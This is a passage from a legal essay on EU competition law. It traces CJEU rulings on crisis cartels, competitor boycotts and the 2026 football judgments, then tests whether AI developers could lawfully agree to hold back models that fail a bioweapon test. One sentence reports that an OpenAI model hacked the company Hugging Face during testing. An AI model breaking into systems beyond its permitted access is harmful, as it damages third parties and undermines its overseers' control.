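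The Court reasoned that without the plan the processors could have become more profitable only by competing harder or by merging. The plan let them avoid both and share the cost of reducing the number of competitors. The €11 levy also discouraged the remaining processors from growing, and because of the restrictions on closed plants, newcomers would have had to build their own at much greater expense.

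This can be reconciled with *Tondela*, although BIDS also acted in a crisis and also claimed that its plan would make the industry more competitive. BIDS meant that the surviving firms would have lower costs and higher profits, not that they would compete more or better with each other. The Portuguese clubs, by contrast, could point to a contest among themselves that their pact might preserve. The CJEU also gave weight to the pandemic because it affected how the clubs competed, not because it caused them hardship.

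The beef judgment casts doubt on White & Case's argument that the short duration of the clubs' pact counted in its favour. The European Court of Justice held that time limits did not alter the beef plan's anticompetitive object and were relevant, at most, to an exemption (paragraph 39). A six-month limit therefore does not by itself prevent a pause from restricting competition by object, although a court could still consider why the pause was to end then.

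The Irish government's encouragement did not protect the processors either. The CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), the Irish competition authority's account of the case, records that the Irish Supreme Court followed the ruling in 2009 and sent the case back to the High Court to consider an exemption. The European Commission intervened with written observations. In January 2011, before the High Court ruled, BIDS withdrew its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs.

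An agreement can also restrict competition by object without reducing the quantity that anyone sells. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the development of a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. According to the European Commission's (2021) summary of its decision, the companies agreed in June 2009 on small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills. Tank size and range together determine how much AdBlue a car can use per kilometre, and so how thoroughly it can clean its exhaust.

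The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they removed the risk that one of them would use it to win customers. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). It classified the conduct as a restriction by object that limited technical development, according to a Commission statement reproduced by EUbusiness. DieselNet reports that this was the first EU cartel decision based only on such a limitation. In April 2025, the Commission fined 15 manufacturers and their association about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles (Bird & Bird, *EU*).

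The car companies had discussed much more than AdBlue tanks. When the European Commission adopted its decision in *Case AT.40178* (2021), its competition department sent them a letter the same day listing the cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies had standardised the filler neck so that drivers could use any AdBlue bottle or pump, and had set minimum quality requirements for parts of the system, which each company remained free to exceed. They had concentrated joint development on one type of cleaning technology while staying free to develop others. They had also prepared a common position on future emissions law, which was acceptable as long as they used it only to influence legislation.

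A company could set stricter quality requirements than the agreed minimum and still keep to the agreement, whereas the tank agreement discouraged every company from doing better. Firms that agree on a minimum level of safety for a product are therefore in a much better position than firms that agree on a maximum.

The letter does not approve every minimum standard. It concerned components, and nobody had promised to keep a car off the market until it met the requirements. A minimum that delays a whole product also limits output, which the tank agreement did not do. The letter expresses the department's view and is not a Commission decision. The fines followed a settlement, so the companies did not contest the classification as BIDS had. *Tondela* did not list limits on technical development among the most harmful types of conduct, and it is uncertain how much context a court would examine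 today.

### Firms that police their rivals

Competitors sometimes act together against a company they believe is breaking the law or selling something dangerous. The CJEU has considered both situations and was reluctant in each to let competitors do the work of a regulator.

Akcenta, a Czech company, exchanged currencies for customers in Slovakia and needed bank accounts there to do so. Three large Slovak banks offered the same service and were losing profits to it. After a meeting in May 2007, they closed Akcenta's accounts and refused to open new ones. Each bank agreed only if the other two did the same, because otherwise it might have lost customers to a bank that kept Akcenta's accounts. The Slovak competition authority fined the three banks about €10 million in total.

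One of the banks replied that Akcenta had no Slovak licence, so excluding it could not restrict lawful competition. In *Protimonopolný úrad Slovenskej republiky v Slovenská sporiteľňa a.s.* (2013), the European Court of Justice held that Akcenta's alleged illegality was irrelevant. The agreement restricted competition by object, and Article 101 protects the structure of the market as well as individual competitors. None of the banks had questioned Akcenta's legality before the authority began investigating them.

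That last fact makes the licence argument look like an afterthought, but the Court also gave a reason that would apply to sincere firms: public authorities, not private companies or their associations, must ensure that others comply with statutory requirements (paragraph 20). Czech officials thought that Akcenta needed no Slovak licence because it dealt with its customers by telephone, but Slovak officials disagreed. Three of Akcenta's competitors were poorly placed to settle a question that government bodies could not.

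The bank also asked for an exemption, arguing that the boycott protected healthy competition. The Court answered that even if the banks had only wanted Akcenta to obey the law, they should have complained to the competent authorities (paragraph 35), so the boycott was not indispensable.

This reasoning is strongest where an authority enforces an existing law. It is weaker where competitors fear a danger that no legislation covers, because they have no one to complain to. But a court might be even less willing to let them exclude a rival that has broken no rule.

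Safety claims were central to the European Court of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and Others* (2018). Roche sold Avastin, a cancer medicine, and Novartis sold Lucentis, which treats eye diseases. Genentech, a Roche subsidiary, had developed both and licensed Lucentis to Novartis. Doctors had begun to use Avastin for eye diseases, which its authorisation did not cover, and they continued after Lucentis arrived because Avastin was cheaper.

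The Italian competition authority found that Roche and Novartis had agreed to exaggerate the risks of using Avastin in the eye. They spread alarming interpretations of the data, played down contrary scientific opinion, and tried to have the official description of the medicine changed. The resulting shift in demand to Lucentis cost the Italian health service about €45 million extra in 2012 alone. The authority fined each group about €90 million.

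The Italian court asked whether such an agreement could restrict competition by object when the scientific evidence at the time could not rule out the risks. The European Court of Justice held that it could if the information was misleading. The information would be misleading if it was intended to confuse the European Medicines Agency and the Commission, and to exaggerate the public's perception of the risks at a time of scientific uncertainty. The Court left it to the Italian court to decide whether the facts met that test. Roche had asked for the side effects to be listed as adverse reactions, but the Agency and the Commission had thought they deserved only a mention among the special warnings and precautions. The companies could not obtain an exemption either, because misleading information is never indispensable.

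The Court also said that when two competitors agree on what to tell the public about a product that only one of them sells, their cooperation may itself be evidence that they have a purpose other than safety (paragraph 91). EU law makes the company that holds the authorisation for a medicine responsible for reporting its risks, so Roche did not need Novartis to report the risks of Avastin. This reasoning applies whether or not the claims about the product are true.

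The ruling does not prevent competitors from sharing accurate information about a danger. The companies' claims were not unlawful just because the evidence was uncertain, but that uncertainty did not excuse exaggerating what was known. Competitors who warn jointly about a risk would be legally safer if they reported the evidence on both sides, gave it to the regulator first, and covered their own products as well as their rivals'.

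## The conditions for using the exception today

Three football judgments from 2026 set out what parties must show to use the Wouters exception when their agreement restricts competition only by effect. The CJEU's Fifth Chamber decided *Tondela* on 30 April, *ROGON* on 9 July and *RRC Sports* (C-209/23) on 16 July. The same five judges sat in the first two cases, and *ROGON* repeats the test from *Tondela* almost word for word.

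### Who may rely on it

The exception began with a bar association that had statutory powers. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026) in *ROGON* records the German Federal Court of Justice's observation that the cases since had involved only two kinds of body: professional organisations on which a state had expressly conferred regulatory power, and the International Olympic Committee and sports federations when they made rules about their own sport. It was unclear whether anyone else could use the exception.

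In *Tondela*, the Portuguese competition authority and the European Commission wanted to limit the exception to rules that an association adopts as a decision. That would have excluded the clubs' no-poach pact, because the clubs had made it themselves, with the league's support. The CJEU disagreed (paragraph 95). The exception can apply to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, whatever form the coordination takes.

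*RRC Sports* also removed a possible requirement that a body have a public mandate to use the exception. FIFA's rules on players' agents apply worldwide, but no public authority ever tasked FIFA with regulating in the public interest. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, the Court nevertheless accepted that FIFA could pursue legitimate objectives through those rules. This counts against Janssen and Kloosterhuis's account of *Wouters*, which made the legislature's role decisive. A state mandate still matters because a body that exercises delegated public power may fall outside Article 101 altogether.

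Neither judgment settles whether competitors can use the exception without an association's involvement. The general test in *Tondela* covers agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by associations (paragraph 91), and *ROGON* adds concerted practices (paragraph 36), which need no association. But paragraph 95 of *Tondela* concerns coordination between an association and its members, and the Court's formal answer covers only a pact that clubs made "in collaboration with" their league. The Court also refused to equate the clubs' pact with the rules of a body responsible for a sport (paragraphs 70 and 71).

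The requirement for an association makes sense only if the Court wanted a body with a recognised responsibility for the whole sector, since competitors could otherwise meet it by setting up an association in a week. Paragraph 70 offers some support for this reading, because it refers to sports associations whose missions public authorities have entrusted to them or recognised. On that reading, a new association of AI developers would be no better placed to use the exception than the developers themselves.

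The wording of the general test supports the broader reading, under which the aim and the means matter regardless of legal form. But no group of competitors acting alone has yet won a case by relying on it.

### Effects on outsiders

Players' agents negotiate contracts and transfers for a fee. The German football federation has more than 25,000 clubs and 7 million members, but agents are not members. The federation therefore addressed its 2015 regulations to clubs and players, and controlled agents indirectly by limiting which agents they could use and on what terms.

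Agents had to register and sign a declaration accepting the rules of FIFA, the federation and the German league. They could not earn a commission on the transfer of a minor. When a club bought a player, they could not take a share of what it might later receive for selling that player. The regulations also required agents' fees to be disclosed and provided for penalties. In 2018 the league's company told clubs that an agent who helped them sell a player could receive a flat sum, or one that rose in steps with the transfer fee, but not a percentage of it.

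The agencies ROGON and MVI Management sued, as did ROGON's founder. A Frankfurt appeal court left most of the regulations in place but ordered the federation to stop making registration conditional on accepting the football bodies' rules, and to let clubs agree on percentage commissions. Both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which found legal writers divided. Some held that the exception cannot cover rules that govern a market outside the sporting competition and that affect firms outside the federation. Others thought any material link to the sporting competition was enough.

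The CJEU examined each condition of the exception and found that effects on outsiders do not automatically mean that a rule fails any of them (paragraphs 50 to 55). Such effects do not by themselves make the rule a restriction by object. They do not prevent it from having a legitimate objective or prove that a milder rule would work as well, and they do not necessarily eliminate competition in the outsiders' market.

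The Court then explained that clubs, federations, players and agents have to interact and to some extent cooperate to keep professional football viable and attractive to spectators, and that all of them lose if it does not remain so. A federation may therefore have to adopt rules that affect the whole "ecosystem" it regulates, including outsiders (paragraphs 58 to 60).

The conclusion is sound, because almost every restriction affects someone outside the group. The Dutch Bar's ban deprived clients of joint firms of lawyers and accountants. The Court similarly said that the fee rules of the Italian geologists and the Bulgarian lawyers affected their clients (paragraph 61). The Bulgarian example is awkward, because the Court had condemned those same fees in *Em akaunt BG*.

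Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026) concludes that the reach of the exception now depends on what a rule does, not on who belongs to the body that made it. That is right, but the outsiders in *ROGON* were suppliers. The judgment concerns firms that "maintain relations with" the members (paragraph 57) and contains no comparable reason for extending the exception to rules that restrict the members' rivals. A body that makes such rules has the conflict of interest that the Court condemned in *Superleague*. AI developers who set security conditions for the cloud companies that host their models would be in a position like the German federation's, but developers who kept another company's model off the market would not.

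### Which aims count

FIFA's Football Agent Regulations, adopted in December 2022, cover agents' work on international transfers and bind FIFA's 211 member associations. An agent who was also vice-president of an agents' association, together with his company RRC Sports, asked a regional court in Mainz to stop FIFA from applying thirteen of the provisions.

Some of the aims FIFA relied on concerned the behaviour of agents, such as conflicts of interest and the exploitation of inexperienced players. Others concerned correcting what it said were anomalies in the market. The Court treated the two groups differently. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) summarises the judgment as holding that a purely economic objective cannot support the Wouters exception, just as it cannot justify an obstacle to free movement.

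Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, in *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations' Governance*, cite paragraph 184 for the rejection of the market-anomaly argument and paragraphs 187 to 189 for the accepted aims. These aims are minimum professional and ethical standards, the prevention of unethical conduct, the protection of players who know little about the transfer system, and the stability of squads during a season. Most of them have no direct link to what happens on the pitch. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, an English arbitration tribunal had rejected the same defence for the rules on agents' pay in 2023, partly because it saw no genuine connection between those rules and sporting fairness. The CJEU did not require such a connection.

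An economic motive does not disqualify a rule that ultimately serves a non-economic objective. The *CONI* judgment (C-424/24 and C-425/24), delivered on the same day as *RRC Sports*, is an example from free movement law. The Italian football federation had banned two former Juventus directors for 24 months over false accounts that concealed player exchanges and inflated the club's profits. Accounting rules are economic on their face, but White & Case report that the Court accepted them as a way to ensure the proper conduct of competitions, because artificial profits affect which players a club can buy and so the strength of its team.

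The party that relies on a non-economic objective must prove that the objective exists, and the national court must verify it. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* describes the Mainz court's task as deciding whether FIFA's rules serve the accepted aims or have been diverted to purely economic ones. AI developers could easily show that preventing a biological attack is a non-economic aim. If they also wanted to end an expensive race with one another, they would have to prove that the race leads them to neglect safety and that their agreement is meant to prevent that neglect.

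The distinction is less clear than it sounds. The Court treated correcting information asymmetries, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other, as a purely economic aim. Yet it accepted the aim of protecting inexperienced players, who are vulnerable largely because agents know more than they do. Janssen and Kloosterhuis had explained *Wouters* itself by clients' difficulty in judging legal advice. After *RRC Sports*, a body with a similar concern would do better to stress the harm to clients than the market failure, though it can still raise the market failure under Article 101(3).

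The Court drew a similar line when it applied the rules on free movement. Stable contracts between players and clubs serve the proper conduct of sporting competitions, but stability in contracts between agents and their clients appeared to the Court to be a purely economic aim, because it mainly protects the agents' business.

### Proportionality in three steps

Under paragraph 98 of *Tondela* and paragraph 38 of *ROGON*, a court asks three questions about a rule with a legitimate objective:

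1. Is the rule suitable for achieving the objective?
2. Is it necessary, in the sense that no other measure would be equally effective and restrict competition less?
3. Are its restrictive effects proportionate to the objective? They are not if, in particular, the rule eliminates all competition on the market.

(The English text of *Tondela* refers in the first two steps to "pleas", an evident mistranslation. *ROGON* has "means".)

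To meet the **suitability** condition, a rule must have a plausible connection to its aim, and the people who made it must pursue that aim consistently. This is why the exemption for short journeys counted against Italy's minimum haulage costs in *API*. In *CONI*, the Court told the Italian court to check whether the federation had a coherent and comprehensive system of penalties for the different kinds of false accounting. Unexplained gaps in a rule suggest that its makers had another purpose, especially if the gaps benefit them.

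**Necessity** gives the rule-maker some protection, because a milder alternative counts only if it would work equally well. This can be hard to judge, as the Portuguese no-poach pact shows. The CJEU accepted that keeping squads stable could in principle justify the pact (paragraphs 96 and 97), but the Portuguese court doubted that it was necessary and proportionate. The union's agreement to extend expiring contracts would have kept most squads together without any promise between clubs, but it would not have kept a player who ended his contract himself.

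On the day of the pact, FIFA also published proposals to let national associations change their season dates and the periods in which clubs can register new players. A registration rule might have kept such a player from playing for a rival that season while leaving him free to sign with one. The Portuguese court would have to decide whether such a rule could have been introduced in time, and whether it would have protected the competition as well as the pact did.

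In the **third step**, under *ROGON*, a court weighs the effects on competition against the public interest in achieving the objective (paragraph 64). The last condition in the 2023 formula was that the restrictive effect must not go "beyond what is necessary", which added little to the requirement of necessity. Now even the mildest rule that works can fail if it greatly restricts competition for a small benefit. The result also depends partly on the nature of the objective (paragraph 55), so a grave danger can justify a restriction that a minor one could not. But the wording suggests that a rule which eliminates all competition fails however important its aim is.

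### Who must prove what

Once an authority or claimant has proved a restriction, the party relying on the exception must show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that it meets every condition (*Tondela*, paragraph 94). The national court must examine all three steps in depth (paragraph 99). The 2026 judgments do not restore the lenient approach of *Wouters*.

The hardest thing to prove is that no milder measure would have been as effective. Nobody can test every alternative, so a court is likely to concentrate on those the challenger suggests and those the parties considered at the time. Slaughter and May advise sports bodies adopting a new rule to record its objective and why less restrictive measures would not have worked. A record made before any dispute is more credible than an explanation lawyers prepare afterwards, though it can damage the defence if it shows that the members mainly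 discussed their profits.

### Rule by rule or as a package

Regulations like FIFA's contain dozens of provisions, and the result of the test can depend on whether a court examines them separately. A court that looked only at the whole could approve a harmful clause along with the useful ones, but if it examined each clause alone, it might reject one that makes sense only in combination with others.

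The German Federal Court of Justice asked whether the answer depends on how close a provision is to the federation's sporting activity. The CJEU held that this closeness is not decisive (paragraph 69). A court should group provisions by the distinct objective they pursue or the distinct effect they produce, and examine each group as a whole (paragraphs 67 to 70). It should not separate inseparable provisions, or a main provision from one that is ancillary to it. For instance, a penalty for failing to register has no purpose without the duty to register.

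The parties to an agreement cannot use its best part to defend the rest. If AI developers agreed on a safety test and on the prices they would charge for models that passed, the test could not justify the agreement on prices.

### FIFA's agent rules as a worked example

*RRC Sports* shows how the conditions work together. The Court sorted the contested rules into five groups, reached different results within them, and left the final decision on most of them to the Mainz court.

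FIFA capped agents' fees at a percentage of the transfer fee or of the player's annual pay. A price cap sounds like a restriction by object, and several courts and tribunals had viewed this one with suspicion. Latham & Watkins list injunctions from Dortmund and Madrid in 2023, and the English arbitration award, which found a restriction by object and by effect. The Court of Arbitration for Sport had disagreed, finding only a restriction by effect that met the conditions of the exception.

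The CJEU came closer to the sports arbitrators' view. According to White & Case, the Court did not regard the cap as a restriction by object, because the cap sets no rigid ceiling and agents can still compete on price and quality. Chaparro Yedro, in *El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol*, explains that the maximum rises with the player's pay or the transfer fee, so agents need not all earn the same.

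The Court also considered the cap suitable for protecting clients, since it can discourage agents from acting against their clients' interests. Presumably an agent who stands to earn a very large sum from one transfer may recommend it even if another club would suit the player better. A cap on pay at least reduces that temptation, so its link to client protection is more direct than the link between haulage prices and road safety in *API*.

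FIFA still has to satisfy the Mainz court that nothing less restrictive would work as well. The agents could argue, for example, that players would be equally safe if every agent had to tell them in advance how much the agent would earn from each possible transfer. They could also point out that clubs, which are FIFA's indirect members, pay agents too, so a cap saves the clubs money. *ROGON* acknowledges that the cost of agents affects clubs' profits (paragraph 44). If the Mainz court found that saving money was the real aim, it would reject the defence before considering proportionality.

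FIFA's limits on acting for more than one side of a transfer are easier to defend. An agent who represents both a player and the club selling him cannot get the best terms for both. FIFA does allow an agent to act for the player and the buying club if both expressly consent, which makes the restriction milder. The Court found these limits suitable for preventing conflicts of interest and not obviously disproportionate, but here too the Mainz court must consider whether there are alternatives.

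**Fee forfeiture.** Agents often receive their fee in instalments. Under one FIFA rule, an agent lost any unpaid instalments for a transfer if the player moved again before his contract ended. This applied even if the agent no longer represented the player and had nothing to do with the second move. The Court considered such a loss arbitrary.

The law firms disagree about whether the Court found the rule to be a restriction by object, which would exclude the exception. White & Case and Macfarlanes report that it did. Latham & Watkins read the judgment as saying only that the rule may be one, and as leaving the final decision to the Mainz court. The official press release, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), fits the more cautious reading, since the only rule it describes as apparently incompatible with Article 101 "in any event" is the no-approach rule. The difference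 may matter little in practice, because even if the exception were available, it is hard to see how taking money from an agent who has done his work would protect players from unethical agents.

The no-approach rule barred an agent from approaching or signing a client whom another agent represented exclusively, except in the last two months of the exclusive contract. The existing agent could renegotiate or renew that contract at any time, so the client might already have signed for another term before rivals could make an offer.

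The Court found that this advantage for existing agents distorted competition and made the rule a restriction by object, according to White & Case (paragraph 158). That finding alone ruled out the exception, but the Court also explained why the rule would have failed the exception's conditions. FIFA said it wanted to give players a clear period in which to choose an agent. Even if that aim was legitimate, FIFA did not pursue it consistently, because the agent with the most influence over the player was exempt (paragraphs 212 and 213).

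FIFA could remove the inconsistency by applying the same two-month period to existing agents. It would still have to show that a clear period for choosing an agent is in the public interest and not just convenient for the trade.

**Disclosure.** Agents had to upload information about their work to a FIFA platform, and FIFA would share much of it with clubs, players and other agents. The Court accepted that FIFA needs information to check whether agents follow its rules. White & Case report that the Court also thought FIFA could in principle justify sharing agents' names, their clients, the services they provided and the sanctions against them.

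It did not accept the disclosure of every transaction's details, including what each agent earned (paragraphs 216 to 218). Anonymised figures could make the market transparent enough, and Chaparro Yedro notes that the full data would let competing agents see one another's fees. Competitors who know each other's prices can more easily stop undercutting each other, so disclosing more than necessary was itself a danger to competition.

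FIFA could in principle justify the rule on sanctions under competition law, but the rule infringed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, because FIFA would have published every sanction regardless of how serious or old it was. A rule that the Wouters exception takes outside Article 101(1) must still comply with other legislation.

FIFA (2026) welcomed the judgment and said that key rules, including the fee cap, "can be justified". That is accurate, but the Mainz court has yet to decide whether FIFA has justified them. FIFA also announced that it would seek an agreement with agents' representatives before its new transfer system starts on 1 January 2027.

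Even if the Mainz court accepts the fee cap under Article 101, the agents can still challenge it under Article 102. The CJEU considered that FIFA may be regarded as dominant in the market for agents' services because of its power to regulate and punish, although it does not work as an agent. The agents could establish an exploitative abuse by showing that a reasonably efficient federation in a comparable position would have chosen rules that achieved the same objectives and harmed agents significantly less. This test is similar to the necessity step of the Wouters exception, but under Article 102 the agents would have to prove that less harmful rules exist.

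## A private AI release consortium

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow or temporarily pause work on frontier models (the most capable ones) if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It added that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in the lead.

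Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that the people building AI increasingly agree that they may soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory can afford to brake alone. An agreement could solve that problem. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

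1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers investigate the capability, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

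### Pausing alone

Article 101 does not apply when a developer pauses by its own decision, because there is no agreement. OpenAI did this in 2026. In August, it disclosed that it had paused AI training for two weeks and announced new procedures after one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Staff must now stop a training run or test immediately if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a model's behaviour is false.

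Anthropic took a different view in August, saying that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The two competitors reached opposite conclusions within days of each other, which makes it hard to suspect them of coordination.

Anthropic's conditional offer in June comes closer to infringing Article 101, because the company told rivals how it would respond if they acted too. Hua and Belfield cite a 2016 case in which the Commission took the preliminary view that container-shipping companies could infringe Article 101 by publicly announcing future price increases, even without direct contact. They also note that a firm is allowed to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Anthropic's statement binds nobody by itself. If a rival answered with a matching promise, an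 authority might treat the exchange as an understanding, but no court has considered this for a safety announcement.

### Five developers and a 90-day hold

A hypothetical consortium has five developers that together make four fifths of EU sales of frontier models. They agree on a test of whether a model would substantially help someone without scientific training to make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer may not sell it for 90 days, and can use the time to repair it or add safeguards. The members remain free to train models and do research, and they still compete on price and sell every model that has passed.

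Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The consortium has an answer to the first two, and it could answer the third in four ways:

- **Majority vote.** A board with one representative from each member reviews the test results and decides by binding majority whether a model may go on sale.
- **Automatic hold.** The members agree on a numerical threshold in advance. A model that scores above it has failed, and nobody votes.
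- **Separate contracts.** Each member signs its own contract with an independent evaluator, which runs the test and tells only that member whether it must wait.
- **Published standard.** The members help to write a public standard that recommends the hold. Each then decides alone whether to follow it.

All four are milder than Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because they restrict sales but not training, and one member's failure does not stop the others. No EU court has ruled on an agreement to hold back AI models, so we can only predict how a court would treat each version from cases in other industries, namely beef, banking and football.

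### Does the hold restrict competition by object?

An authority would first examine the members' promise not to sell a finished product. Like the promises of the Irish beef processors and the German car manufacturers, it could count as a limit on production or technical development. Hua and Belfield thought that binding norms against releasing some AI products could restrict competition by object. They also point out that the Commission worries more about cooperation between developers when a product is close to launch, and a hold applies immediately before launch.

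Under *Tondela*, the members cannot rebut this charge by citing an aim that is neutral for competition, and the hold's aim of preventing a biological attack appears to be neutral. They therefore need arguments about competition itself.

One argument is that the hold removes very little competition. Suppose the members launch twenty models a year and one fails. Customers wait three months for that model and can buy the other nineteen in the meantime. Nobody may extend the hold to a model that passes, and any member may apply stricter tests, whereas the car manufacturers' agreement discouraged each of them from doing better. The CJEU interprets the concept of restriction by object narrowly and accepts that unusual circumstances can take an agreement outside it.

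The authority would reply that the twenty models are not equally important. A model capable enough in biology to fail the test is probably also among the most capable at everything else, so the hold would tend to delay the launch that rivals fear most. The members could answer with figures showing which models had failed in trials of the test and how many customers had wanted them.

The members could also argue that a market for AI can exist only if the products are safe enough to sell. Football clubs need reasonably stable teams to compete, and the CJEU treated protecting that stability as favourable to competition. AI developers might say that they likewise depend on governments and the public tolerating their products. There is some evidence for this. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's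 Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026 because of concerns about their capabilities. A disaster caused by one developer's model could close the market to all developers for much longer.

This argument is ingenious but probably too broad. Makers of aircraft, medicines and baby food could make the same argument, and almost any safety agreement between competitors would then count as pro-competitive. Developers have also sold AI models for years without a joint hold, whereas a football league has never worked without rules about who may play for whom.

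The members also could not easily use the imagined ferry companies' argument that customers cannot judge the danger and so fail to reward careful firms, because the victims of a biological attack are mostly bystanders. A customer who wants help with accounting loses nothing by choosing a model that would also help a terrorist. The members' better argument is therefore that the hold does little harm to competition, and the strength of that argument depends on which version of the hold they choose.

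### A majority vote

Suppose one member plans to launch a model in March, while two others expect to launch competing models in May. If those two and one more member vote against the first model, it cannot go on sale until June. The two competitors may be voting honestly, but they gain from the delay. The CJEU objected to the same conflict of interest in *Superleague* and *OTOC*.

Those cases concerned power over outsiders, whereas the consortium's members have accepted the board's power over themselves. That difference probably would not make the vote lawful, because the customers who have to wait for the model have not agreed to the arrangement. Letting members block each other's launches also lets competitors decide who sells what, and when.

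The members would also have to share test results for unreleased models with one another. Hua and Belfield warned that a similar practice, in which a developer gives competitors a "heads-up" before a release so that they can raise safety concerns, could restrict competition by object. It reveals future research and launch plans and gives competitors a chance to agree on a delay.

The best defence of a vote is that a board could notice a danger that the test missed, or see that a model had failed for a trivial reason. The members also employ many of the few people who understand such models. Written criteria, reasons for every decision and an independent appeal would make the vote more defensible. But outside experts could make the same judgements without gaining from a delay, so the vote would probably fail the necessity step of the Wouters exception even if a court did not find a restriction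 by object. A vote is the version most likely to be unlawful, although no court has ruled on one like it.

### An automatic hold

A fixed threshold removes the board's discretion. Like the nandrolone limit in *Meca-Medina*, it applies directly to the danger, and developers know it in advance.

The hold is still an agreement between competitors not to sell something, and the members jointly set the threshold. Hua and Belfield warned that influential companies could skew release norms against a rival or a new entrant. For example, if all five members sell access only through their own servers, they can monitor users and block dangerous requests. They might choose a test that counts such controls in a model's favour and that nearly every downloadable model fails. That could be justified, since people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but it would also disadvantage rivals who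 release downloadable models. The members would have a stronger case if independent scientists set the threshold on published evidence, after hearing from developers outside the group.

The members should also avoid telling each other about failures. Otherwise four of them would learn that the fifth had nothing new to sell for 90 days, and could keep their prices up. Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs such notices, because one developer's failure stops the others. The consortium's members can largely do without them, because everyone can see whether a model is on sale. Training runs are harder to monitor, and Anthropic observed that developers can hide them far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo.

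A fixed 90-day hold is hard to justify under the exception. If a developer repairs its model in three weeks, the remaining ten weeks protect nobody. The members could solve this by ending the hold as soon as the model passes a new test. It is harder to deal with a model that is still dangerous on day 90. Putting it on sale then would mean the hold had only postponed the danger, but a hold with no final date, while protecting the public better, would restrict competition more. The members would have to explain what the 90 days are for, such as building safeguards or giving health authorities time to prepare.

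A court could plausibly classify the automatic hold either way, but it is somewhat more likely to find a restriction by object, because the Court gave no weight to good intentions or time limits in the beef judgment. The narrow trigger is the best reason to decide otherwise, but no court has yet considered whether a safety threshold can keep an agreement from being classified as a restriction by object.

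### Separate contracts with an evaluator

If each member deals only with an evaluator, the members may not have agreed on anything with one another. Each contract is still an agreement, but its parties do not compete, and competition law is generally less strict about agreements between non-competitors.

A developer in Anthropic's position would hold back only if its rivals did too, so it would want to know that they had signed. But if each contract took effect only when all five developers had signed, a court would probably treat the contracts as one agreement between competitors. It might do the same if the five had settled the terms at a joint meeting.

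Firms cannot escape competition law by coordinating through an intermediary. Hua and Belfield cite AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that helped to run a chemicals cartel. The Court of First Instance held it liable in 2008 even though it sold none of the chemicals. Hua and Belfield still consider an outside auditor much safer than having developers inspect each other. The auditor must work independently of the companies that fund it and accept all developers on objective terms. It must also share developers' commercially sensitive information only in aggregated or anonymous form, if at all.

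Even if a court found an agreement between the five, it would be much less harmful than one based on a majority vote. No competitor decides whether another may launch, and the members learn nothing about each other's plans. Each member waits only because of its own model's result. This version therefore has the best chance, of the three with a binding hold, of avoiding a restriction by object and reaching the exception.

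The members would then face the same obstacle as in the other binding versions. The CJEU has not yet decided whether competitors can rely on the exception without an association that has a recognised responsibility for their sector, and an evaluator they hired themselves would be unlikely to count as such an association.

### A published standard

Hua and Belfield considered voluntary safety standards generally lawful if companies are free to ignore them, the procedure is open and transparent, and everyone has access to the result on fair terms. Their example was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. It published voluntary guidance and consulted the public, but Hua and Belfield advised it to explain more clearly how it made its decisions. They relied on 2011 guidelines that the Commission replaced in 2023, but voluntary standards would still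 carry much less legal risk for a consortium's members than a binding hold.

A consortium that only recommends withholding a model may not need the exception, because a recommendation that each firm is free to reject does not by itself limit anyone's sales. But if the members assured one another that they would all comply, they would have made an agreement, whatever the document said. No court has examined a standard that recommends withholding AI models, so the members could not be completely certain of their legal position.

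The main drawback is practical, since a developer that feared losing the lead could ignore the standard. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. A standard might do better, because its requirements would be more precise and customers could demand to know whether a model had met them.

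According to Felstead, the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that competitors have made an agreement. Hua and Belfield found a similar conflict in OpenAI's Assist Clause. The arrangement is more likely to be lawful if more competition remains, but it then does less to slow the race.

### Proving a danger that has not occurred

If a binding hold restricts competition only by effect and the members can rely on the exception, they must prove that they meet its conditions. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a legitimate objective. Proving that the hold would make an attack less likely is harder, because no one has yet carried out an attack of the kind the members fear.

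*Meca-Medina* gives the consortium's members some support, because the sports bodies could ban nandrolone without waiting for athletes to die. But the swimmers in that case had to show that the nandrolone limit was wrong, whereas the members would have to show that their own limit was justified.

The members could begin by testing whether people without scientific training plan the production of a pathogen much more successfully with a model than without it. If they do, the experiment would establish the model's capability even though no attack has happened. The members would then need evidence that some people would try to use the model for this purpose, which they might obtain from security agencies or their own records of blocked requests.

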